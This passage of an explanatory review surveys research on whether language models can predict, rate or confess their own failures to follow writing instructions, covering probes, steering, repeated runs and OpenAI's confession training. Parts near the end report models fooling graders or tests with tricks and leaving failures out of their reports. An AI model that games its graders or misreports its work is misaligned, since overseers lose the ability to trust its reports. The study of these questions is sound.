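Effort ratings offer another hint. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, so the ratings can't depend on the task alone. The effort ratings also kept some predictive value after the researchers controlled for outside ratings of difficulty. But those outside ratings may not capture what is hard for language models in particular, so the effort ratings could still reflect difficulties that models share.

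Changing what a model knows gives a more direct test. Fu and colleagues measured how well seven small and mid-sized models could predict which factual questions they would answer correctly, then trained the models on more facts. All seven answered more accurately after training, but the AUROC of their predictions fell for six of them. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 39% to 51% correct, while its AUROC dropped from 0.739 to 0.519, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. If its predictions had been based on its current knowledge, they should have remained as reliable after training.

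### Do the results apply to writing instructions?

Coding tasks, exam questions and conjectures are very different from instructions like "do not use commas". The most direct test on writing and formatting instructions is still Dong and colleagues' experiment with two small Qwen models. No similar test of a current leading model appears to have been published by early December 2026. The table compares the Qwen results with advance predictions on other kinds of task.

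| Source | Model | Task | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Writing instructions | 0.52 |
| Dong and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Writing instructions | 0.55 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Software repairs | 0.64 |
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Factual questions | 0.72 |
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Factual questions | 0.82 |

Qwen2.5-7B predicted its own success much better on factual questions than on writing instructions. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured its predictions. Dong and colleagues used the number the model wrote, while Fu and colleagues calculated how probable "yes" was compared with "no" as the model's next word. That probability can vary between questions even when the model would write "yes" to all of them. Written numbers can be almost unrelated to accuracy. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*,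 Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) asked ten small models to state their chance of answering a factual question correctly. The average correlation between stated chance and accuracy was 0.04 before the models were trained to improve their estimates and 0.73 after.

Dong and colleagues used a sample with as many failures as successes, so a shortage of failures doesn't explain the low AUROC. They also tried a measure of how familiar a prompt's wording was to the model, and it too did no better than guessing. But a probe of the models' activations reached an AUROC of about 0.76 on the same prompts, so the activations carried information that the models' stated confidence didn't.

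Larger models could well do better than these two. In Fu and colleagues' tests on factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.52 for a model with half a billion parameters to 0.82 for one with 32 billion. But Barkan and colleagues found no such general trend on code, so size alone is a weak reason to expect better predictions.

The overconfidence results carry over less well than the ranking results. A model can't be overconfident by 77 points on a test it nearly always passes. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on IFEval, so it would be overconfident by only 4.1 points even if it always predicted success. GPT-5.5 scored 75.9% on IFBench, where always predicting success would make it overconfident by 24.1 points. The amount of overconfidence therefore depends more on the difficulty of the test than on the model's judgement.

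General knowledge of difficulty should help a lot in predicting failures on writing instructions, because some of the risk is visible in the request. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models short writing tasks with 1 to 12 constraints, all checked by programs. On average, the models met a single constraint 71% of the time, but met all eight constraints in 5.7% of the tasks that had eight. Suppose one model had these two success rates, and half of its requests had one constraint and half had eight. A rule that only counted constraints, giving high confidence to requests with one and low confidence to requests with eight, would have an AUROC of 0.84.

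A model needs to know more about itself to state an accurate probability of success than to rank requests by difficulty. In Vasileva's test, GPT-5.5 fully complied at least half the time until there were seven constraints, while Llama 3.1 405B fell below that rate at two. Both models could rank requests by counting constraints, but for a request with three, GPT-5.5 should state a much higher probability of full compliance than Llama.

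Predicting the effect of an instruction's wording would be a harder test. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the phrasings that lowered Claude Opus 4.8's performance were different from those that lowered GPT-5.5's, and probably little training text describes which phrasings cause trouble for which model. A model that lowered its estimate for exactly the phrasings it handles badly would show self-knowledge that the capability test couldn't detect. Requests for exact word counts, worded several ways and run with reasoning switched off, would be an easy way to look for it.

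Most users never ask for a prediction, so it also matters whether models give warnings unprompted. A warning is most clearly needed when no answer can satisfy the request. *VCIFBench* (2026) includes 100 video-related requests with requirements that are reasonable individually but contradict each other. In 94.1% of responses, the model went ahead without pointing out the conflict, usually meeting some of the requirements and ignoring the rest. The models had to understand a video as well as the instructions, so text-only requests might produce more warnings. But if models seldom warn users that a request is impossible, they are unlikely to warn them about one they only might fail.

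### What a weak prediction is good for

Even an AUROC as low as 0.64 can save a user some work. Suppose a model fails 24 of 100 requests and the user has time to check 25 answers. Checking the 25 with the lowest predicted success would find about nine failures, if the model's confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for successes and failures, compared with about six for 25 picked at random. The gain is modest, but asking the model for a prediction takes very little compute. For a rule such as a word limit, though, a program could check all 100 answers and find nearly every failure.

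Weak predictions are more useful when failure is expensive or when no checker exists. For example, models with only a rough ranking of the contracts earned money once they declined enough of them. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* describes software that decides for the model whether to try again or stop, using the model's judgements before and after each attempt. People may not predict their own performance any better than models do. Barkan and colleagues cite a study of trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which language models generally predicted their performance at least as accurately as humans did.

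For these uses, a warning that ten simultaneous constraints are risky, for example, is equally helpful whether it comes from self-knowledge or from a general sense of difficulty. The source matters when someone has to choose between two models, or when a developer has just updated one, because two models with the same general sense of difficulty will give similar answers about themselves even if one follows the instruction far more often.

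No advance prediction can remove the part of the risk that comes from chance. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), two small Qwen models attempted simulated household tasks several times each. Their confidence in the first few steps separated hard tasks from easy ones well, with an AUROC of about 0.83. But their confidence at the very start predicted which attempts at the same task would succeed no better than guessing. This is to be expected, because those attempts differ little, if at all, at the start. Similarly, finding which attempt missed a required word count means checking the finished text.

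## Ratings of finished answers and signals inside the model

When no checker is available, the easiest way to check a finished text is to ask the model that wrote it for a rating. Heo and colleagues ran the most direct test of such ratings on writing instructions, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025. They used two Llama 2 chat models from 2023, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and two small models from 2024, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini. These models followed IFEval's instructions only 54% to 64% of the time, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest. But the study showed that a test like this can easily measure the wrong thing, and this problem remains with newer models.

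### Six ways to score an answer

Each model answered IFEval's prompts, and IFEval's checkers marked which answers complied. Heo and colleagues then scored the answers in six ways and used AUROC to measure how well each score separated compliant answers from the others.

Two of the methods involve asking the model. For *stated confidence*, it reads the instruction and the answer and replies with a whole number from 0 to 9. For the *two-option question*, it has to say whether the response does "(A) Follow instructions" or "(B) Not follow instructions". The researchers don't use the letter it picks. They take the probabilities $p(A)$ and $p(B)$ that the model assigns to the two letters as its next token, and the score is

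$$\frac{p(A)}{p(A)+p(B)} .$$

Three more methods use the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. If the answer has $t$ tokens and $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given everything before it, then

$$\text{sequence probability} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_t, \qquad \text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_t)^{-1/t} .$$

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing between at each step, so low perplexity is treated as a sign of confidence. Entropy, averaged over the answer, measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens.

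There is little reason to expect token probabilities to reveal a broken constraint. In the Moon sentence, the word that breaks the limit is also likely, so it lowers the perplexity.

The last method is a linear probe. It takes the activations $h$ from one layer of the model as it processes the text, and computes

$$P(\text{compliant}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}} .$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and constant $b$. Heo and colleagues trained each probe on 70% of the examples, with the checkers' verdicts as labels, and tested it on the other 30%. Researchers like linear probes because they can read what a state contains but are too simple to learn the task themselves, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains. A weighted sum can't count words, so if it detects a wrong word count, the model's activations must already contain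 something related to the error.

### Close to guessing

On the models' own IFEval answers, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53. The two-option question did about as well, at 0.47 to 0.57, and perplexity and entropy never exceeded 0.50. Only sequence probability reached 0.61, for the larger Llama model, probably because of answer length.

Non-compliant answers tended to be longer. For the smaller Llama model, they averaged 298 tokens, compared with 241 for compliant answers. When commas were banned, non-compliant answers averaged 246 tokens and compliant ones 49, presumably because a short answer has fewer places for a comma. Sequence probability falls with every extra token. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 12-token answer has a sequence probability of about 0.0002 and a 24-token answer about 0.00000006, though both have a perplexity of 2. Sequence probability therefore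 gives long answers low confidence regardless of content. This helps predict failure when long answers fail more often, but for some constraints, such as required keywords, compliant answers were often longer.

The quality of the writing also affected the scores. Heo and colleagues had GPT-4 ignore the added instruction and judge how well each answer carried out the basic task. The table shows the smaller Llama model's average rating for each kind of answer.

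| Average rating (0 to 9) | Good prose | Weak prose |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the instruction | 7.53 | 7.00 |
| Broke the instruction | 7.42 | 6.64 |

Good prose that broke the instruction received a higher rating (7.42) than weak prose that followed it (7.00). On average, good prose raised the rating by about 0.65 points, and following the instruction raised it by less than 0.25.

The wording of the question explains at least some of this. The paper describes stated confidence as the model's estimate that the response follows the instruction, but the published prompt asks for an "overall score" in which higher numbers mean "better overall performance". A score of 7.42 for a well-written text that breaks a constraint may be a sensible answer to that question. The low AUROC for stated confidence is therefore poor evidence that these models couldn't judge compliance. The two-option question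 does ask about following instructions, so it is better evidence, and its scores were also close to guessing.

Some mistakes are also easier to see than others, which makes it hard to compare how well models judge their own answers. A model that omits a keyword can spot its error more easily than one that uses the keyword twice instead of three times. GPT-4 rated how well each answer followed its instruction, again from 0 to 9. For the larger Llama model, compliant answers averaged 7.48 and non-compliant ones 6.37. For the smaller one, the averages were 7.10 and 6.56, a narrower gap that suggests its mistakes were subtler.

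GPT-4's ratings also varied widely within each group. If they followed bell curves, they would separate compliant from non-compliant answers with an AUROC of only about 0.55 to 0.60 for the four models. This estimate is rough because the ratings probably don't follow bell curves, but it suggests that GPT-4, the leading model of the time, also judged these answers poorly.

### Gross errors and subtle ones

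To remove these three influences, Heo and colleagues made new sets of answers and had all four models score the same texts. For the *controlled* set, GPT-4 wrote three answers of similar length to each prompt: one that followed the instruction, one that clearly broke it and one that only just broke it. One prompt asks for a short résumé for a refinery operator that includes the words "friends" and "Hanson". The answer that clearly breaks the instruction has neither word, and the one that only just breaks it has only "Hanson". For the *realistic* set, they collected answers from five small and mid-sized models and did not adjust their length. In both sets they kept only answers that GPT-4 had rated highly for quality.

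The table gives the range of AUROC values across the four models.

| Score | Own IFEval answers | Gross errors | Subtle errors | Realistic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50–0.53 | 0.64–0.71 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.48–0.53 |
| Two-option question | 0.47–0.57 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Perplexity | 0.43–0.48 | 0.58–0.62 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.42–0.52 |
| Sequence probability | 0.48–0.61 | 0.42–0.48 | 0.47–0.52 | 0.61–0.63 |
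| Entropy | 0.44–0.50 | 0.43–0.57 | 0.46–0.57 | 0.46–0.51 |
| Linear probe | not reported | 0.72–0.79 | 0.51–0.58 | 0.61–0.72 |

The models' stated confidence detected gross errors clearly better than guessing would, and probes did better still. Neither helped much with subtle errors, such as a thirteen-word answer to a request for twelve words. Most of the errors that a user is likely to overlook are also subtle.

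The results for sequence probability confirm the effect of length. Sequence probability ranked second to the probe on the realistic set, where wrong answers were longer. Once GPT-4 had matched the lengths of right and wrong answers, the measure's score for gross errors fell below 0.5.

Prose quality only partly explains the poor results on IFEval. Stated confidence did no better than guessing on the realistic set, even though that set contains only well-written answers. The type of error seems to matter more. Even the gross errors may have been easier to spot than intended. The published example also gives the operator ten years of experience when the request said five, so a model could mark it down without looking for the keywords.

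In the controlled set, the models judged GPT-4's writing, so their scores there measure how well they assess a text, not how well they know their own performance. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models tend to be overconfident about their own writing, so they may do worse when judging it.

The breakdown by type of constraint is based on too few answers to be reliable. For instructions to answer in a given language, several probes have an AUROC of 1.00 on the realistic set, but that set contains only twelve such answers, of which about four would have been in the test portion.

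### The ban on commas

Heo and colleagues single out IFEval's punctuation rule, a ban on commas, which the models usually broke even though they seemed able to recognise violations. Compliance ranged from about 10% for Phi-3-mini to 24% for the smaller Llama model. But when the models rated GPT-4's texts, their stated confidence separated compliant answers from gross errors with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.73. The researchers suggest that the models couldn't avoid the violations they recognised because nearly all their training text was full of punctuation.

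That is plausible, since recognising a comma requires much less than writing a whole answer without one, but the evidence for it is limited. On their own answers to these prompts, the models' ratings had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.54. On GPT-4's texts, every model's result for commas was within 0.02 of its average over all types of instruction. The models were about as good at spotting this error as any other gross error, but much worse at avoiding it.

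Small models have since learned to leave out commas. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B complied with a ban on commas in 99.2% of 120 answers and Qwen 2.5 7B in 97.5%. Llama complied with a ban on colons in only 65.8%, because it kept writing headings such as "Step 1:". The quality of the answers fell sharply under such bans, even when they complied, so a model that rates overall quality would now tend to give compliant answers lower scores.

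### Newer models as judges

Nobody appears to have repeated Heo and colleagues' test on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest equivalent is *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested models as judges of finished texts. Its benchmark, VIFBench, pairs 820 instructions with texts, of which 391 comply and 429 don't. Each instruction combines two to ten constraints, including at least one that a program can check, such as a word count, and at least one about topic or tone. The researchers created each violation by changing the instruction for a compliant text, so the texts that violate their instructions are as well written as those that comply.

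Each model saw two worked examples and then gave a yes-or-no verdict on every text. For such verdicts, the AUROC is the average of the share of compliant texts the model accepted and the share of violations it rejected. The last column gives the AUROC calculated this way from the published results.

| Model | Violations passed | Compliant texts rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 7% | 0.56 |
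| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 1% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58% | 9% | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 27% | 28% | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 29% | 0.79 |

GPT-4.1 approved 347 of the 429 noncompliant texts, so its approval was weak evidence that a text complied. Its rejections were far more informative, because it rejected only 2 of the 391 compliant texts. Su and colleagues found that it tended to estimate word counts instead of counting. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, caught most violations but also rejected many compliant texts.

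GPT-4.1's errors depended heavily on how it was asked to check the texts. When a prompt improved by an optimisation program told it to go through the constraints step by step, it passed only 41 violations but wrongly rejected 173 compliant texts. Splitting the instruction into separate constraints and having GPT-4.1 judge each one led to fewer errors in total, with 81 false passes and 49 false rejections. Letting it also write short programs for the constraints that code can check reduced these to 23 and 18. In most, perhaps all, of the 23 false passes, GPT-4.1 had altered the text while copying it into the checking program, and the altered version complied.

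These models come from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may make different mistakes. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), GPT-5-Pro checked whether outputs had the required format, and people then reviewed a sample of its verdicts. Whenever they disagreed with it, GPT-5-Pro had been too strict, for instance about whether an answer was concise. The reviewers found no clear violations in the sample, so the sample can't show how many GPT-5-Pro would have missed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models on general questions and found that newer models were not always better calibrated.

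A better prompt might have helped the older models too. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a judging prompt that names one constraint and tells the model to keep it separate from "overall narrative quality". The prompt also asks for reasoning first and allows only 0 or 1 for exact formatting rules. Heo and colleagues' prompt for stated confidence did the opposite on every point. Running both prompts on the same answers would show how much of the old result was due to the prompt.

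### Signals before the first word

Heo and colleagues' probes work on finished text. In a companion study, *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?* (2024), Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues looked at activations after the model had processed the prompt but before it had written anything. They searched for a single direction in those activations that separated prompts the model would go on to follow from prompts it would not. A direction is a list of weights, like $w$ in the probe, and a prompt's position along it is the weighted sum $w \cdot h$.

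The direction predicted compliance with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88 on new tasks with familiar types of instruction, but it was close to chance on new types of instruction. A developer who trained such a probe on keywords and comma bans could therefore use it when a new poem or letter has to follow those rules, but couldn't expect it to flag a missed word count.

The researchers also tested whether the direction affects what the model does. They added a multiple of it to the activations while the model processed the prompt, a technique called *steering*:

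$$h' = h + \alpha w .$$

Steering raised compliance by 2 to 6 percentage points without making the answers worse, and random changes of the same kind did less. The gain is small, and it may be partly overstated because the researchers found the direction using the same prompts.

A prompt's position along this direction depended more on its phrasing than on how hard the task or instruction was. This fits the large wording effects that Zhan and colleagues measured in WISE. It could also explain why the direction doesn't generalize to new types of instruction, since a comma ban and a word limit share little phrasing.

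In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) used a separate direction for each instruction, calculated by subtracting the activations for a request without the instruction from those for the same request with it. Adding this direction to the model's activations improved compliance with rules about format, length and required words. Each direction represents the instruction itself rather than a prediction of success, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

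More recent work on signals before the answer mostly concerns mathematics and code. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict a problem's difficulty. The best rank correlation between predicted and rated difficulty was 0.88 for competition problems, whose ratings were based on human results, and 0.58 for school problems, whose ratings were based on language models' results. The two sets contain different problems as well as different kinds of ratings, so this comparison alone can't show that models represent difficulty for humans better than difficulty for models.

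*LLMs Encode Their Failures* used probes on a model's activations to predict both human difficulty and the model's own success rate on the same competition problems. The probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's success rate. It is therefore easier to predict from a model's activations which problems people find hard than which ones the model will fail.

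On mathematics problems, a linear probe predicted whether the most common of five answers from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B would be right. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, the model's success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. One would expect this drop if success increasingly depended on work the model hadn't done yet. But a more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so at least some of the information was present in a form the linear probe couldn't use.

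A probe's accuracy can also overstate how much the activations reveal. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) tested whether activations at the end of the prompt showed which of five ingredients a model would leave out of a dish. An early-layer probe was right 77.4% of the time, the same as always predicting the more common outcome for each ingredient, included or left out. The best probe, from a later layer, reached 83.8%, so the activations added only a little information about the particular dish.

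### When repeated answers disagree

Running the same request several times can also reveal uncertainty, without access to the model's internals. If a model gives three different answers to a sum, at least two of them are wrong. For factual questions, researchers often measure this uncertainty with *semantic entropy*. They group the answers by meaning, and the entropy is high when the answers are spread over many groups.

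Answers to a writing instruction can vary and still all follow it. In an example from Heo and colleagues, "Regular exercise strengthens muscles" and "Regular exercise reduces stress" both follow the user's instruction, but they would produce high semantic entropy because they mean different things. A model could also write the same thirteen-word sentence about the Moon five times, which would look like complete certainty, and break the word limit every time.

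Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, avoided the problem by comparing verdicts instead of texts. They wrote 30 prompts with simple constraints, such as describing the weather without any digits, and ran each prompt five times on two GPT-4o models and two Claude 4.5 models. A program marked each answer as compliant or not. The instability of a prompt is the entropy of those marks,

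$$H = -\sum_a p(a) \ln p(a),$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of the five answers that got mark $a$. If all five get the same mark, $H$ is 0. A split of four to one gives 0.50, and three to two gives 0.67. The model failed a prompt if most of its five answers broke the constraint.

Instability predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.963 on constraints, compared with 0.68 on school mathematics and 0.66 on multiple-choice questions. The constraints figure is based on only about 30 failures, because GPT-4o passed all 30 prompts and the other three models each passed two-thirds of them.

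Measuring instability also has limited practical value because it requires a checker, and anyone who has one can simply use one of the five answers that it passed. The same problem arises when comparing a measured property across answers. Word counts of 12, 12, 13, 12 and 11 would show that a model is unreliable on a request, but a program that can count the words can also compare each total with the limit. Repeated runs are more useful for estimating how often a prompt will fail when a company plans to use it thousands of times.

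Instability also can't detect errors that a model makes consistently, because five failures score 0, the same as five successes. Over all three kinds of task, the models gave the same answer five times in 421 cases, and 40 of those answers were wrong. In the 99 cases with some disagreement, 61 were wrong. A system that declined to answer whenever the runs disagreed would have raised accuracy from about 81% to 90.5%, but it would have missed 40 of the 101 errors. Arana and colleagues call these high-confidence failures and attribute them to systematic misconceptions. In writing tasks, a strong habit, such as always adding an opening line that breaks a word limit, would also cause consistent errors that instability can't detect.

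### Does a readable signal mean that the model knows?

A probe might predict failures from a model's activations even if the model doesn't know it will fail, just as a blood test can show a doctor a coming illness while the patient feels fine. To build a probe, someone has to collect hundreds of attempts, label each as a success or a failure, and fit the probe's weights. The result could show that the model represents its own chances of success, or only that an observer has learned which activations tend to come before a failure.

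The sceptical reading is strongest when failure can be predicted from the request alone. A model's activations represent the prompt, so a probe can pick up anything in the prompt that correlates with failure. In Vasileva's results, the number of constraints alone was a good guide to full compliance, so a probe that had only learned to detect that number would predict compliance well. To rule this out, researchers compare the probe with a simple program that uses only the text. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* includes two such programs, one based on the length of the question and one based on its words.

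| Model and task | Linear probe | Words only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, code | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, code | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The first row is good evidence that the probe used information beyond the surface of the question. In the other rows, someone without access to the model's activations could have matched most or all of the probe's performance. On competition problems, the probes also predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human difficulty ratings did. This is some evidence that the probes detect something specific to the model, or at least to language models, as Ashuach and colleagues' comparison of probes across models was for facts. Neither study by Heo and colleagues reports a comparison with a program that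 reads only the prompt.

A signal could also be present without affecting the model's behavior. Steering provides evidence against this, because changing the activations along the direction changed how often the models complied. In Lugoloobi and Russell's experiments, steering Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B towards "easier" improved its accuracy on mathematics problems of every difficulty. Part of the improvement may have come from fixing a general fault, since in a published example the unsteered model repeated one word until it ran out of space. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses another causal test, called patching, which copies activations from a run in which the model reasons into a run in which it answers directly, to see whether the direct answer becomes correct. It did for 17% of the activations in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

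These tests show that some of the activations help produce the answer. To know that the answer will fail, the model would also have to use this information to judge itself, for example by warning the user or revising the text. A direction in the activations could make a model more likely to follow an instruction without affecting the confidence it reports when asked.

Some evidence suggests that stated confidence comes from somewhere else in the model. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced high stated confidence on factual questions to a small group of components that respond very little to whether the answer is right. Changing ten of them brought stated confidence much closer to accuracy. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that two measures of the same model's confidence can disagree. In conversations about factual questions, the probability a model gave to its answer being true ranked right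 answers above wrong ones well. The confidence it stated in words didn't respond to evidence and changed mainly with the number of turns in the conversation, though the effect of turns came mostly from Qwen2.5-7B.

Whether a model "knows" can depend on the method used to test it. When Dong and colleagues tested small Qwen models on writing instructions, a probe did much better than the models' stated confidence. Training might teach a model to put such an internal signal into words.

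A developer can use a probe to predict failures without settling whether the model knows it will fail. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* describes a system that uses activations to estimate the chance that each mathematics question will be answered correctly, then sends the question to a cheap or an expensive model accordingly. On one set of problems, it matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. This approach could also work for instructions about writing that no program can check, but the developer would need labelled examples of each type of instruction, because the direction that Heo and colleagues found did not generalise to new types.

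## Training models to report their failures

Developers can use a probe to predict when a model will fail, but users see only what the model writes. To inform users as well, developers can try training models to report their own failures, before or after they answer. Ordinary training does little to reward such reports.

### What ordinary training rewards

Developers refine models with *reinforcement learning*. The model writes many answers, a grader gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the grader is a program that counts words, a thirteen-word sentence that misses the requested length gets the same low score whether or not the model admits the error. If the grader is a person or another model judging overall quality, an admission can lower the score by pointing out a flaw the grader would have overlooked.

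Admitting a possible failure can break the instruction. Suppose a model is asked for a twelve-word sentence about the Moon, writes one correctly, and adds, "This may be one word too long." A strict checker counts the seven extra words and fails the answer.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students taking an exam. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. The version in *Nature* is titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

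Telling a model that errors will be penalised doesn't fix this. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 leading models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, let them decline to answer and asked them to maximise their expected score. On questions about mathematics, medicine and science, they almost never declined, whatever the penalty. As the penalty grew, their scores soon fell below what they would have got by declining every question.

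In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (September 2026), Feng, Goodman and colleagues measured how training that rewards only the result affects a model's admissions of failure. They first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to admit failed attempts at an arithmetic puzzle in which it must combine four numbers to reach a target. They then rewarded it only for solving puzzles, and repeated this second stage 20 times.

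The 20 resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The average was 63%, close to the 68% before this stage, and half the runs ended above 68%. Whether ordinary training suppressed admissions here therefore depended largely on chance. In the most extreme of eight further tests, ten runs continued from the same half-trained model with different random sampling, and their final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%.

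The reward did discourage admissions, because it applies to a whole answer and so penalizes every word of a failed attempt, including the sentence that admits the failure. When Feng and colleagues exempted that sentence from the penalty in three pairs of runs, admissions rose by 19 percentage points on average. But larger follow-up experiments didn't show that the exemption reliably made the runs more alike.

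A penalty for drifting from the starting model on failed attempts worked better. It cut the standard deviation of admission rates between runs from 19 points to 9, although the models then solved somewhat fewer puzzles. Smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models showed much less variation between runs. These results come mostly from small models on arithmetic and path-finding puzzles, so they don't show how stable admissions are in commercial models.

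### A separate report

OpenAI's confession method, published in December 2025, has a model report its failures separately from its answer. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a report that lists every instruction the answer should have followed, stated or implied, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any ambiguities or difficult judgements. A second model grades the report only for honesty, meaning completeness and accuracy. According to OpenAI, this grade never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it broke an instruction.

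OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used the confession step in 25% of the training.

A model could in principle also learn to deceive the grader that scores its report, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests with a trick. Reinforcement learning favours the trick. If a false denial in the report would also succeed half the time, an honest admission earns more reward as long as the grader accepts it more than half the time. The grader probably will, because the model can point to the trick, and checking one specific claim is easier than searching a whole answer for faults.

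The chef's letter comes from an experiment on word counts that tested this argument. The researchers deliberately used the same grader, which was poor at counting, for both the answers and the reports. As the model learned to fool the grader with false labels, the grader caught fewer of the failed answers. But the model's reports became more accurate, and by the end of training it admitted nearly 100% of its failures.

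A model that always reported failure would also reach 100%, but Barak and colleagues rule this out because the reports were highly accurate for answers that complied too. A more serious gap is that they didn't repeat the training without the reward for honest reports. They expect the rate of admissions would then have stayed the same. But a model may get better at recognising a trick as it learns to use it, so some of the improvement may have happened without that reward.

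### What the 4.4% figure means

OpenAI reports that the probability of a "false negative" was only 4.4%, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. A false negative here is a case in which the model broke an instruction and didn't confess. The 4.4% is therefore a share of all cases, and the share of failures that went unadmitted is higher. For example, a 4.4% false-negative rate would mean that a model left 10% of its failures unadmitted if it failed 44% of the time, or 88% if it failed 5% of the time.

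This matters for simple instructions because strong models rarely fail them. If GPT-5 had reported success on every IFEval prompt, its false-negative rate would have been 4.1%, slightly lower than OpenAI's figure, even though the reports would have been useless.

DeepLearning.AI's article *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives a breakdown for five tests of hallucination, in which models state false information as fact.

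| Share of all cases | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model hallucinated in 42.1% of cases, including 2.9% where it didn't confess, so it failed to admit about 7% of its hallucinations. That is a good result, but about 22% of its confessions were false alarms (11.0 out of 50.2 percentage points). These shares are approximate because the published figures add up to only 95.3%.

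A good average can also include evaluations where the model does poorly. In 11 of OpenAI's 12 evaluations, the model confessed to at least half of its failures, but in the other it confessed to fewer than half.

Other models also make false admissions. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B admitted to habits such as inventing citations and promoting itself when answering 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have those habits. Two Qwen models did so for at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's admissions may have been true, since a model can invent citations without special training. But a user can't treat a model's admission that it broke a rule as proof that it did.

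### Concealing a failure and not noticing it

A model can leave a failure out of its report for two reasons. It may have information about the failure and not report it, as when it describes a trick in its reasoning but conceals it in its answer. Or it may have misjudged its answer, for instance by counting thirteen words as twelve. Both produce the same false report, but they need different remedies.

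OpenAI found that in almost all the unadmitted failures, the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Barak and colleagues add that deliberate misbehaviour is easier to confess than confusion, because a model that used a trick on purpose can describe it.

A reward for honesty helps least with honest mistakes, which make up most errors in word counts. It encourages a model to report its own count but doesn't make that count correct. If a model miscounts the Moon sentence as twelve words, it may honestly but falsely report that it followed the length limit. The chef's letter was an easier case because the model already doubted its counts before it answered.

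A model has to recheck its answer to catch an honest error, and it can do this when it writes its report. Training can encourage such checks. Feng and colleagues found that, on one kind of puzzle, models hardly ever checked their attempts or declared them failures until the training data included examples of checking.

A model that notices a failure may still not report it. On the arithmetic puzzles, the researchers inserted a message after a failed attempt saying that a verifier had found it incorrect. The model admitted failure no more consistently than when they inserted only a paragraph break, which had come just before admissions in its training examples. Supplying the first few words of an admission had a larger effect. A model can therefore fail to report an error because it never checks for one or because nothing prompts it to begin the report, and an observer usually can't tell which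 happened.

### Honesty or thoroughness

It is unclear whether confession training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in its reports before or after the training. The tests gave the model an incentive to break rules, but no obvious incentive to lie about it afterwards. If there was little dishonesty to remove, the training may have made the reports more thorough instead.

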